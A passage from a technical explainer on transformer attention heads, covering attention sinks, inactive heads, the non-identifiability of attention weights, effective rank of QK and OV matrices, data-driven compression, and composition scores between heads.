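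The theorem concerns an artificial task, but some trained heads switch on and off in much the same way. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B, found by Barbero and colleagues, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but, on Wikipedia text, attends to the first token.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracked the first token through Llama 2 7B and found that its share of the attention and the length of its residual vector both jump around layer 2. Normalisation removes the length before any head reads the vector, so the growth can affect heads only by changing the vector's direction. If one large component dominates the residual vector, the normalised vector points almost entirely along it. Later heads could then learn to read that direction in keys and ignore it in values. The timing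 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Ran-Milo and colleagues, who traced the sink in GPT-2, conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures, because other models have sinks but lack at least one of the components they identified.

### Removing the need for a sink

A head can also add nothing when a gate controls its output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that the gate depends on the input and can shrink the output to zero, so the head doesn't need a sink. The learned sink terms in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash serve the same purpose inside the softmax, where they take up attention weight without adding anything to the output. Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't develop in models with gated attention or in models based on Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a fixed-size state.

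Some softmax models depend on their sinks much less than others. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* describes work by Rulli and colleagues on masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens over several steps and let every token attend to all the others. The sinks in these models move or vanish from step to step, and masking the strongest ones during generation reduces performance only slightly.

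A token can also receive heavy attention even if its value vector isn't small. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot by generating 50 action tokens, of which the first and last receive heavy attention because of their rotary positions. Across 18 layers and three stages of generation, their value vectors' lengths averaged 103% and 102% of the mean for all action tokens. Heavy attention at a fixed position therefore doesn't establish that the head is inactive. Some researchers also interpret sinks in language models as places where the model stores information for later use.

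### An exact null space and a small value

With all of a head's attention on one token, its output is zero only if that token's value is zero. Real heads always leave some weight on other tokens, and the values of those tokens could cancel a small nonzero value at the sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) limits how large the sink's value $v_s$ can be. If the sink gets at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V_{\max}$ and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then

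$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $V_{\max} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.63. The sink's value vector can therefore be several times longer than the output, but only if the other tokens' contributions cancel most of it.

A value can be small either because the normalised vector $x$ lies almost entirely in the null space, or because its component in the read subspace points along directions with small singular values. The ratio $\lVert P_V x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, where $P_V$ projects onto the value-side read subspace, distinguishes the two cases. For a random direction in GPT-2 small, this ratio is about $\sqrt{64/768} = 0.29$. A much lower ratio indicates that the vector is close to the null space. If the ratio is near 0.29 and the value is still small, the cause is small singular values.

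A sink with a small value vector can still contribute noticeably to a head's output. With weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes as much as a token with weight 0.03 and a value vector of length 3. But under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so its value vector is the same in every text that starts with the same special token. The head then adds nearly the same vector each time, which carries almost no information about the text.

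### Inactive heads

A head that is inactive throughout a text should be removable for that text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six measures of inactivity.

| Measure | The head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Weight of the first token | its average attention to the first token is high |
| Entropy | its attention is concentrated on few tokens |
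| First value | the first token's value is short |
| Average value | its values are short on average |
| Last output | its output at the last token is short |
| Average output | its output is short on average |

Each measure also had a version that divides a head's score by its layer's average, making twelve measures in all. The researchers applied them to 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For every question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that a measure picked out. They looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

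That share averaged 4.6% with the first-token measure. With the best of the other eleven measures for each model, it averaged 12.2% and ranged from 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% in a fine-tuned OLMo 2. The average output relative to the layer was the best measure for 8 of the 14 models. The 12.2% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best measure for each model using results from the same test.

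Measuring attention to the first token thus misses many removable heads. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, selecting 15% of the heads on MMLU required lowering the cutoff to 7.7% of the attention. At that cutoff, a head can be selected even if it gives over 90% of its attention to other tokens.

Some removable heads still have sizable outputs. In the same model, the 15% of heads with the smallest relative outputs included some at nearly 46% of their layer's average, and the researchers could remove 19.5% before accuracy fell by more than 1%. Removing such a head may do little harm because other heads supply the same information or because the test doesn't require it. "Inactive" in this study therefore means removable for a given test, a weaker condition than having every attended token in the value-side null space. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured outputs before $W_O$, where their lengths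 depend on the basis inside the head.

### A second null space, over tokens

A head's output can also leave its attention weights undetermined when no value is small. Suppose position $i$ attends to $n$ tokens with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and we change each weight by $t_j$. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to one if

$$\sum_j t_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j t_j = 0$$

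The first condition consists of $r$ equations, one per value coordinate, and the second adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, the solutions form a space of at least $n - r - 1$ dimensions. For $n = 512$ and $r = 64$, that is at least 447 dimensions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. So whenever $n > r + 1$, infinitely many attention patterns give exactly the same output.

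The toy text has $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$ such direction. D's value $(1, 1)$ lies midway between B's $(2, 0)$ and C's $(0, 2)$, so moving weight from D to B and C in equal parts, or the reverse, leaves the output unchanged. D's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.234. S's weight can't change, because no other token has a zero value and the weights must sum to one. The output therefore determines how much attention S gets, even though S adds nothing to it.

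Under a causal mask, position $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, so its attention pattern can vary along at least $\max(0,\, i - r - 1)$ dimensions without changing the head's output. With $r = 64$ and values in general position, only one pattern produces a given output at each of the first 65 positions. Over a text of 512 tokens, the free dimensions add up to $447 \cdot 448 / 2 = 100{,}128$. Without the mask, the total would be $512 \cdot 447 = 228{,}864$.

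Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, derived the bound for BERT, which has no causal mask. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They concluded that the weights are not identifiable when the number of tokens in the text exceeds the head dimension. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises this threshold by one token.

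### Effective attention

To remove the undetermined part, Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into two perpendicular parts. One lies in the space of all $t$ with $\sum_j t_j v_j = 0$ and has no effect on the output. They call the other part effective attention. If the values span all $r$ dimensions, it has a simple formula:

$$a_j^{\perp} = v_j^T G^{-1} o, \qquad G = \sum_m v_m v_m^T, \qquad o = \sum_m a_m v_m$$

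Here $o$ is the head's output before $W_O$. In the toy text, effective attention is 0 for S, 0.058 for B, 0.177 for C and 0.118 for D. A token in the value-side null space always has zero effective attention. Unlike value-weighted attention, effective attention does not depend on the basis inside the head.

The formula also shows that effective attention depends on the raw weights only through the output, so it can't recover how the head distributed its attention. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all sets that give the same output, with negative weights allowed. If two tokens have equal values and the head gives them 90% and 10% of its attention, both get an effective attention of 50%.

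The numbers need not sum to one because the definition leaves out that condition. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, restored the condition and claimed that the resulting weights can't be negative. A head with $r = 1$ and the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 is a counterexample. If the last token gets 99.7% of the attention and the others get 0.1% each, their method assigns the first token about −0.098, so the weights sum to one but aren't always a probability distribution.

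Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT-base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and for longer passages their correlation fell as length increased. Raw attention in the middle layers peaks at [SEP], a special token that marks the end of a passage, but effective attention had no such peak. In one head they examined closely, the weight on [CLS], the special token at the start, also disappeared, though they warned against generalising from a single example.

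In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks and used an image classifier to sort attention maps by shape. A vertical stripe means that most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually the special ones, and a block means that tokens attend within their own sentence.

| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
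|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

Vertical stripes became rarer in all five tasks, and blocks became more common in the four that compare two texts. In the final layer, [SEP] and punctuation received less weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. [CLS] kept about as much weight as before, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' one example.

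The percentages warrant some caution because the classifier was trained on raw attention maps, which contain no negative numbers, while effective attention can. Text length is another reason for caution. Raw and effective attention are identical when a text has at most 64 tokens and its values are linearly independent, and Brunner and colleagues report that MRPC's development examples average 58 tokens. Such a large change on MRPC therefore suggests that the values had lower rank or that padding was counted as tokens.

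Text length also affects the weight that effective attention gives a token with a small value vector. In a text of 50 tokens with linearly independent values, a [SEP] token whose value has norm 0.001 keeps its entire raw weight. The weight would drop to zero only if the value were exactly zero. Value-weighted attention shrinks smoothly with the value's norm, so it is the safer measure for finding sinks in short texts.

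### What an attention map can still tell

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied that an alternative attention pattern counts only if queries and keys can produce it. Most alternatives exceed the rank limit of $r + 1$ on the logarithms of a head's attention weights. The researchers took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and randomly constructed 1,000 alternatives for each. Every alternative required a full-rank score matrix, which a head with $r = 64$ can't produce.

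Random alternatives are expected to have full rank, so the experiment doesn't rule out special ones of low rank. Counting free parameters suggests that such alternatives exist. Without a causal mask, and if queries and keys can be chosen freely, the patterns a head can produce for $n$ tokens form a family of $2nr - r^2 - r$ dimensions. Fixing the output imposes at most $nr$ conditions, which leaves at least $r(n - r - 1)$ dimensions. Without the rank limit, $n(n - r - 1)$ dimensions would remain, so the limit reduces the number to about $r/n$ of that, or one eighth for $n = 512$ and $r = 64$.

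If the keys are fixed and only one token's query can change, a small change to the query generally changes the output, because the query and the output both have $r$ components.

In a trained model, the weights are fixed and the text determines the residual vectors, so the QK computation produces exactly one attention pattern for a given text. We can record this pattern by running the model. The lack of identifiability means only that we can't infer the pattern from the head's output.

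The recorded pattern also contains information that effective attention discards. If an edit changes token $j$'s value by $\Delta$ and leaves the keys unchanged, the head's output before $W_O$ changes by $A_{ij}\Delta$. With other patterns that give the same original output, this change would be different. In the toy text, S has an effective attention of zero, but raising its fourth slot by 1 after normalisation would raise D's second value coordinate by 0.647. A raw attention map therefore shows how strongly a head would pass on a change in each token's value. The length of $A_{ij} W_{OV}\,x_j$ shows how much each token contributes now.

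## How many of its dimensions a trained head uses

A head with $r = 64$ can read at most 64 directions of the residual stream in each role, but its weights may scale some of them far more than others. Even if the weights scale all 64 equally, the residual vectors of a real text may vary along only a few of them. The architectural bound $r$, the effective rank of the weights, and the effective rank of the queries, keys and scores on real text are therefore separate quantities. In GPT-2 small, the effective rank of the typical head's weights is about 25 times that of its scores.

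### Measuring effective rank

Effective rank, unlike rank, discounts weak directions. Let $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_m \sigma_m^2$ be the share of a matrix's squared strength that lies in its $k$-th singular direction. The threshold rank is the smallest number of directions that hold a set share $\tau$, and the entropy rank measures how evenly the strength is spread:

$$R_\tau = \min\{k : p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge \tau\}, \qquad R_H = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

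If $n$ directions are equally strong, $R_H = n$. If one direction has all the strength, $R_H = 1$.

An effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula and threshold. For example, if the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the shares are 72.7%, 18.2%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The first two shares add up to 90.9%, so $R_{0.9} = 2$, but $R_{0.95} = 3$ and $R_{0.99} = 4$. The entropy is 0.823, so $R_H = 2.28$. Some definitions of entropy rank leave the singular values unsquared, which would give 3.36. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, is 1.77.

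### Trained weights against random ones

Even a random matrix has unequal singular values, so a trained head should be compared with a random one of the same shape. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, makes this comparison for the QK matrices of GPT-2. A random QK matrix with $d = 768$, $r = 64$ and independent normal entries in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ should have a participation ratio of about 55. Most GPT-2 heads come close to this value. The exceptions are mostly in the earliest layers, where one or two singular values are much larger than the rest.

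Training can change a head and still leave its spectrum looking random, because singular values give the strength of each direction but not the direction itself. For example, the successful heads in Amsel and colleagues' farthest-vector experiment had nearly equal singular values because their $W_{QK}$ was close to a multiple of the identity.

OV matrices in GPT-2 medium also use most of the 64 dimensions available to them. Their first 64 singular values decline roughly exponentially, and the rest are zero. This gradual decline is hard to see on a logarithmic plot of the whole spectrum because the drop after the 64th value makes the earlier ones look almost equal.

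Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured the threshold rank of every head's QK matrix in five models, and of the same heads' scores on text. The table gives the median threshold rank, which is the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the squared strength. The column for random weights comes from the known distribution of singular values for a product of two large random matrices.

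| Model | $r$ | Random QK matrix, about | Trained QK matrix | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 52 | 49 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 55 | 38 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 108 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 128 | 105 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 109 | 66 | 10 |

GPT-2 needs almost as many directions as random weights would, while the other four models need only 60 to 70% as many. Lee calls the spectrum of the weights flat in every model, which is fair for GPT-2 but an overstatement for the rest. The blog post likewise reports that larger models have lower participation ratios relative to $r$, most clearly in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

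Something other than size, perhaps the training recipe, must account for much of the difference from GPT-2. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports a mean $R_{0.9}$ of 21.2 out of 64 for the QK matrices of SmolLM2-135M, a model about as large as GPT-2 small. The mean is 20.0 out of 64 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 out of 256 for Gemma 3 4B. Those two models had weights stored in 4 bits, but rounding adds noise in all directions and so tends to raise effective rank. Effective rank also varies widely between heads. In Gemma, 3 of 136 heads have an effective rank of 10 or less, including one in the first layer with rank one.

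### Why training may concentrate the weights

Weight decay is one possible cause. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent amounts to a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The penalty applies to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, and many pairs of factors give the same $W_{QK}$. The cheapest pair costs

$$\min_{W_Q^T W_K = W_{QK}} \big(\lVert W_Q \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K \rVert_F^2\big) = 2\sum_k \sigma_k$$

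where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $W_{QK}$. This is a penalty on their plain sum, and it favours concentration. A head with singular values 3 and 1 has a squared strength of 10 and costs 8. A head with the same squared strength in a single direction costs only $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$. The same holds for $W_O$ and $W_V$. RoPE rules out some of the factor pairs, so for heads that use it the formula gives only a lower bound on the cost.

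Training a product of two matrices also favours a few directions. Suppose a direction has strength $\sigma = ab$, where $a$ comes from $W_Q$ and $b$ from $W_K$, and that the loss falls at a rate $g$ as $\sigma$ grows. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ to $a$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, $\sigma$ grows exponentially, at the rate $2g\sigma$. If two directions both start at 0.01 and one has twice the $g$ of the other, the slower one will have reached only 0.1 when the faster one reaches 1. A head that starts from small weights would therefore gain its directions one after another, and its effective rank would grow during training.

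Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, so these calculations show a tendency but not how strong it is in a real model. Some trained heads have extremely weak directions. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found that in the most extreme cases the largest squared singular value is millions of times the smallest, which makes the weakest direction less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest. The post leaves open whether these directions are unused or only numerical artefacts.

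### Scores on real text

The last column of the table comes from 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, Adam Smith and the King James Bible. For every head, Lee computed each token's score for every other token, subtracted the mean of each row, which doesn't affect the softmax, and took the SVD of the result. Between 2 and 11 components accounted for 90% of the variance, and the number hardly changed from text to text.

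The toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$ shows how evenly spread weights can give such concentrated scores. Without the divisor, its score is $x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_3$, and both singular values of its QK matrix are 1. Suppose the first slot has a typical size of 3 in a text, the second and third have a typical size of 1, and all three vary independently around zero. The two terms then have typical sizes of 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 81/82, or about 99%, of the variance. The effective rank at 90% is therefore 2 for the weights but 1 for the scores.

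Part of the concentration probably comes from attention sinks. If every query gives the first token a high score, the score table has one column of large values, which makes the table close to a rank-one matrix. Lee's companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), shows such a head in Llama 3.2 1B. With the row means subtracted, the first token's score averages about 6.1, while a token's score for itself averages about 1.5. GPT-2's query biases, which pull attention towards the first token, would have a similar effect. They may help explain why a single component holds 72% of the variance in GPT-2 but only 41 to 46% in the other models. Query biases alone can't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 also has them and its figure is 41%.

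The gap between weights and scores depends heavily on the threshold. At 99%, the scores need 18 to 40 components and the weights 54 to 107, so the ratio falls from 5–25 to 2–3.5. For the models with RoPE, the comparison isn't exactly equivalent, because only the scores include the rotations. The score tables also include scores for later tokens, which a causal mask would remove.

The head uses the attention weights after the softmax, and the weak components affect these more than their variance suggests. Lee rebuilt the scores from their ten strongest components, which hold 90 to 98% of the variance. In the median head, the absolute changes in a row's attention weights then summed to between 0.31 and 0.46. This sum counts each shift twice, once where attention is lost and once where it is gained, so about 16 to 23% of the attention had moved to different tokens. With 40 components, this fell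 to between 2.5 and 7%.

The weak directions still lie outside the null space. Heads use more of them on longer texts. Across the 16 models in Lee's companion paper, the top 20 components hold 98% of the score variance at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens. The keys span all $r$ dimensions once the text is long enough. In GPT-2 at 256 tokens, the strongest direction of the keys is typically 49 times as strong as the weakest, but the weakest singular value is still far from zero.

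### Heads whose keys are nearly identical

In some heads, the queries or keys lie mostly along one direction. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that attend to a token a fixed distance back, such as the previous token, which produces a diagonal line in a plot of attention. They ran Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens and selected the heads that put an average of at least 10% of their attention on the token at some fixed distance below five. In each model, the first singular direction of either the queries or the keys of these heads, measured before RoPE, held over 90% of the squared strength on average.

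The residual vectors and weight matrices had much higher effective ranks, so neither alone is the cause. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings have a similar component along one direction that the head reads strongly, so every token gets nearly the same query or key. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in Qwen to large query and key biases. They checked these explanations only in the first layer, where no earlier layer has mixed the tokens.

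With identical queries and keys, only position can make one score differ from another. RoPE turns the score of position $j$ for position $i$ into a sum of waves,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{r/2} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i - j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where $\theta_l$ is the rotation rate of the $l$-th pair of numbers, and $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ come from the shared query and key. The head attends to the distance at which the waves add up best. If this account is right, the words shouldn't matter, and the researchers tested that with texts of random tokens. The diagonals persisted, and most heads kept more than half of their usual attention at the preferred distance.

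These ranks are not comparable with those of the scores in the table, because Cheng and colleagues did not subtract the mean. For example, the first coordinate holds 99% of the total squared norm of the keys $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, so they look almost rank one. Without RoPE, the shared 10 cancels in the softmax and only the second coordinate can affect attention. Subtracting the mean leaves only that coordinate. With RoPE, the shared part produces the positional pattern these heads use, so subtracting it before the rotation would hide that pattern. Anyone who reports that a head's keys are nearly rank one should say whether they subtracted the mean.

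### Which directions a model can lose

Compression offers a more direct test, because deleting an unimportant direction from a head should do little harm. Choosing which directions to delete from the weights alone works poorly. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* cut the key and value projections of two small models from 64 dimensions to the strongest 32, which held over 95% of the squared strength. At most 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original output. Token match is a harsh measure, since one changed token can alter everything after it, but the predicted probabilities were also far from the original ones.

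Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A3*, chose the directions with data. Their method records residual vectors on sample texts and computes $C_Q$ and $C_K$, the averages of $x x^T$ over the querying and the attended tokens. It then takes the SVD of

$$C_Q^{1/2}\, W_{QK}\, C_K^{1/2}$$

keeps the strongest directions, and undoes the stretching. For a head without RoPE, this gives the smallest possible squared error in the scores on those texts at a given rank. In the toy head with slots of typical size 3 and 1, the singular values change from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1, so the method would keep the direction that dominates the scores. For the OV matrix, the method uses the attention-weighted averages of the residual vectors in the same way.

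The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text for two models without RoPE. CLOVER, the comparison method, applies the same SVD to the QK matrix but does not use the data.

| Share of the KV cache removed | MPT-7B, CLOVER | MPT-7B, A3 | MPT-30B, CLOVER | MPT-30B, A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.78 | 8.05 | 13.07 | 6.73 |
| 40% | 795 | 9.19 | 23.47 | 7.40 |
| 60% | 7,895 | 15.58 | 95.45 | 11.28 |
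| 80% | 14,434 | 849 | 1,524 | 46.72 |

The text can clearly depend on a direction that looks weak in the weights. The results also count against Lee's conclusion that no fixed projection can exploit the low rank of the scores. A fixed projection fails when it is chosen without data, but Wong and colleagues chose their directions once, from 128 text samples, and the smaller model's perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 9.19 as the cut increased from 20% to 40%.

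Perplexity can understate how much a model loses when parameters are removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 10% of the parameters raised perplexity from 6.26 to 7.93, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.2% to 23.9%. That experiment also compressed the layers between the attention layers, and for models with RoPE the method can only drop whole pairs of numbers, so the decline did not come only from removing the heads' weak directions. Even so, the result suggests that a direction with little effect on average text may still be used.

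Choosing new directions for every prompt should allow more compression. *AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) does this for the stored keys and values. It weights the keys by the prompt's queries, so it can discard a direction along which the keys vary widely if no query has a component along it. It weights the values in proportion to the attention their tokens receive, and leaves the most recent tokens uncompressed. Abdali and colleagues report results on a par with the full cache on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, while using about half the memory. Even with directions fitted to the prompt, the saving they report is much smaller than 2 to 11 components out of 64 or 128 might suggest.

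### Several functions in one head

If a text uses only a few of a head's directions, other texts may use the rest. Lee suggests that this explains the gap between weights and scores, but did not measure how much the dominant directions of two texts overlap. A fixed projection succeeds in MPT, which suggests that the overlap is considerable.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions inside a head by switching its singular directions individually. Each direction gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For the OV matrix, a mask of 1 passes on the original input along that direction, and a mask of 0 substitutes the input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. Training then adjusts the masks, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimise

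$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term measures how much the masked model's predictions $p_m$ differ from the original predictions $p$, and the second pushes masks towards zero, so a direction keeps a high mask only if the task depends on it.

In one task, the model had to work out which of two named people receives something in a sentence. Earlier research had identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few singular directions within these heads mattered for the task, and that a single head combined several subfunctions along different directions. In a pronoun task, scaling individual directions up or down shifted the model's predictions towards "he" or "she". Describing a head as performing one function can therefore be too coarse, even if removing the whole head has the expected effect.

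The SVD's directions don't necessarily match the head's functions, though. Suppose the toy head's $W_O$ has perpendicular columns of length one, so that the head copies the third and fourth slots with equal strength. Both singular values of the OV matrix are then 1, and the SVD can return $e_3$ and $e_4$, or $(e_3 + e_4)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_3 - e_4)/\sqrt{2}$, or any other rotation of the pair. With the diagonal pair, switching off one direction would damage both copying functions. If the singular values are 1 and 0.99, the decomposition is unique, but a tiny change to the weights can still rotate its directions substantially. This is a concern for heads whose singular values decline gradually, because neighbouring values are often close.

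When several singular values are close together and a clear gap separates them from the rest, the space their singular vectors span is much more stable than the individual vectors, so it is safer to attribute a function to that space than to one vector. The SVD also returns at most $r$ directions for a QK or OV matrix, all orthogonal. A head could serve more than $r$ functions along overlapping directions if few of them were active at once, and the singular vectors could not then give each function its own direction.

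## Finding which earlier outputs and features a head reads

A head's weights determine which directions it can read, but what those directions contain depends on earlier layers. Tracing what a head reads means splitting the residual stream into the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, then measuring how much of each part passes through the head's input matrices. The weights alone give an average over all possible inputs, while recorded residual vectors allow the measurement to be made for a single attention score on a real text.

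### What dimension counting leaves open

Two subspaces with dimensions $a$ and $b$ inside a $d$-dimensional space must share at least $a + b - d$ dimensions, and random subspaces share no more than they must. An earlier head's write subspace has $r$ dimensions and a later head's key-side null space has $d - r$. The forced overlap is therefore

$$r + (d - r) - d = 0$$

If both heads have random weights, the later head reads part of every nonzero output of the earlier head, because none of those outputs lies entirely in its null space. But an earlier head's write subspace can also fit inside the null space. In GPT-2 small, the null space has 704 dimensions, enough for eleven heads to write to separate 64-dimensional subspaces without affecting the later head's keys. The rank-nullity theorem therefore doesn't determine how much of one head's output another head reads.

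With random weights, an average of $r/d$ of an output's squared length falls in the later head's read subspace, or 8.3% in GPT-2 small. An overlap between two heads is therefore evidence of communication only if it exceeds the overlap expected between unrelated heads.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier head's output. Q-composition affects its queries, K-composition its keys and V-composition its values. To see how K-composition enters a score, suppose an earlier head at position $j$ attends to position $m$ with weight $A_{jm}$ and adds $A_{jm} W_{OV}\,x_m$ to the residual stream there. Leaving aside normalisation and position effects, the later head's score for position $j$ then gains

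$$\frac{A_{jm}}{\sqrt{r}}\; x_i^T\, W'_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_m$$

where the prime marks the later head. If the earlier head writes only to the later head's key-side null space, the product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ is zero. The composition score measures the size of this product relative to its factors:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W'_{QK} W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W'_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

Q-composition uses the transpose of $W'_{QK}$ instead, and V-composition uses $W'_{OV}$.

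The SVD gives the baseline for this score. Let $p_k$ be the share of the earlier matrix's squared strength in its $k$-th direction, $u_k$ the direction it writes to, and $p'_l$ and $v'_l$ the matching share and read direction of the later matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, p'_l\, (v'_l \cdot u_k)^2$$

The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages $1/d$, and the shares of each matrix sum to one. So the expected value of $\mathrm{CS}^2$ for unrelated heads is $1/d$, whatever their singular values. The baseline for $\mathrm{CS}$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$.

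By the same formula, the score can't exceed $1/\sqrt{r}$ if either matrix has equal singular values, even if the later head reads everything the earlier one writes. For $r = 64$ this limit is 0.125, so a composition score of 0.12 can mean almost complete overlap, although the scale formally runs to 1. A score above the limit requires both matrices to concentrate their strength in a few directions.

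Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape before plotting their results for a two-layer model without neurons. Their original figure, published in 2021, nevertheless contained an error. They had written a library to speed up calculations with products of low-rank matrices. Moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, and the library used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't work. For example,

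$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both products have trace zero, but their norms are 0 and 1.

For K-composition, the library should have computed the norm of $W_Q'^T W'_K W_O W_V$ but instead used a rearranged product such as $W'_K W_O W_V W_Q'^T$. The norm of the rearranged product also depends on how well the directions the earlier head copies from match those the later head's queries read. These must match for an induction head, because the previous-token head copies a token's identity to the next position and the induction head compares that identity with that of the current token. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other composition.

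The original figure showed significant K-composition with only one head in the first layer. The corrected figure still shows this, but two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The text beside the original figure also says that most heads compose much less than random matrices would, which needs to be rechecked with the correct formula.

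QR decompositions give a safe shortcut for computing the norm of the full product. If $W_Q'^T = B_Q T_Q$ and $W_V^T = B_V T_V$, that norm equals the norm of the $r$ by $r$ matrix $T_Q W'_K W_O T_V^T$. Multiplying out the full product for one pair of heads is enough to catch an error of this kind.

### Comparing subspaces without their singular values

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score lets a few strong directions hide how much two subspaces overlap as a whole. Their alternative uses only the subspaces. If $P$ projects onto the earlier head's write subspace and $P'$ onto one of the later head's read subspaces, the projection kernel is

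$$\mathrm{PK} = \mathrm{tr}(P P') = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \cos^2 \theta_k$$

The $\theta_k$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. PK ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $r$ for identical ones. If each subspace is spanned by some of the coordinate directions, PK is the number of coordinate directions they share.

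The composition score depends on how strongly a head writes along each direction, while PK does not. Suppose the later head, with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$, has keys that read $e_1$ and $e_3$ with equal strength, and an earlier head writes along $e_1$ and $e_2$. They share one direction, so PK is 1, which equals its baseline. If the earlier head writes three times as strongly along $e_1$ as along $e_2$, the composition score is $3/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.67$, above its baseline of 0.5, and the heads appear connected. If the two strengths are swapped, the score is $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, and the heads appear isolated.

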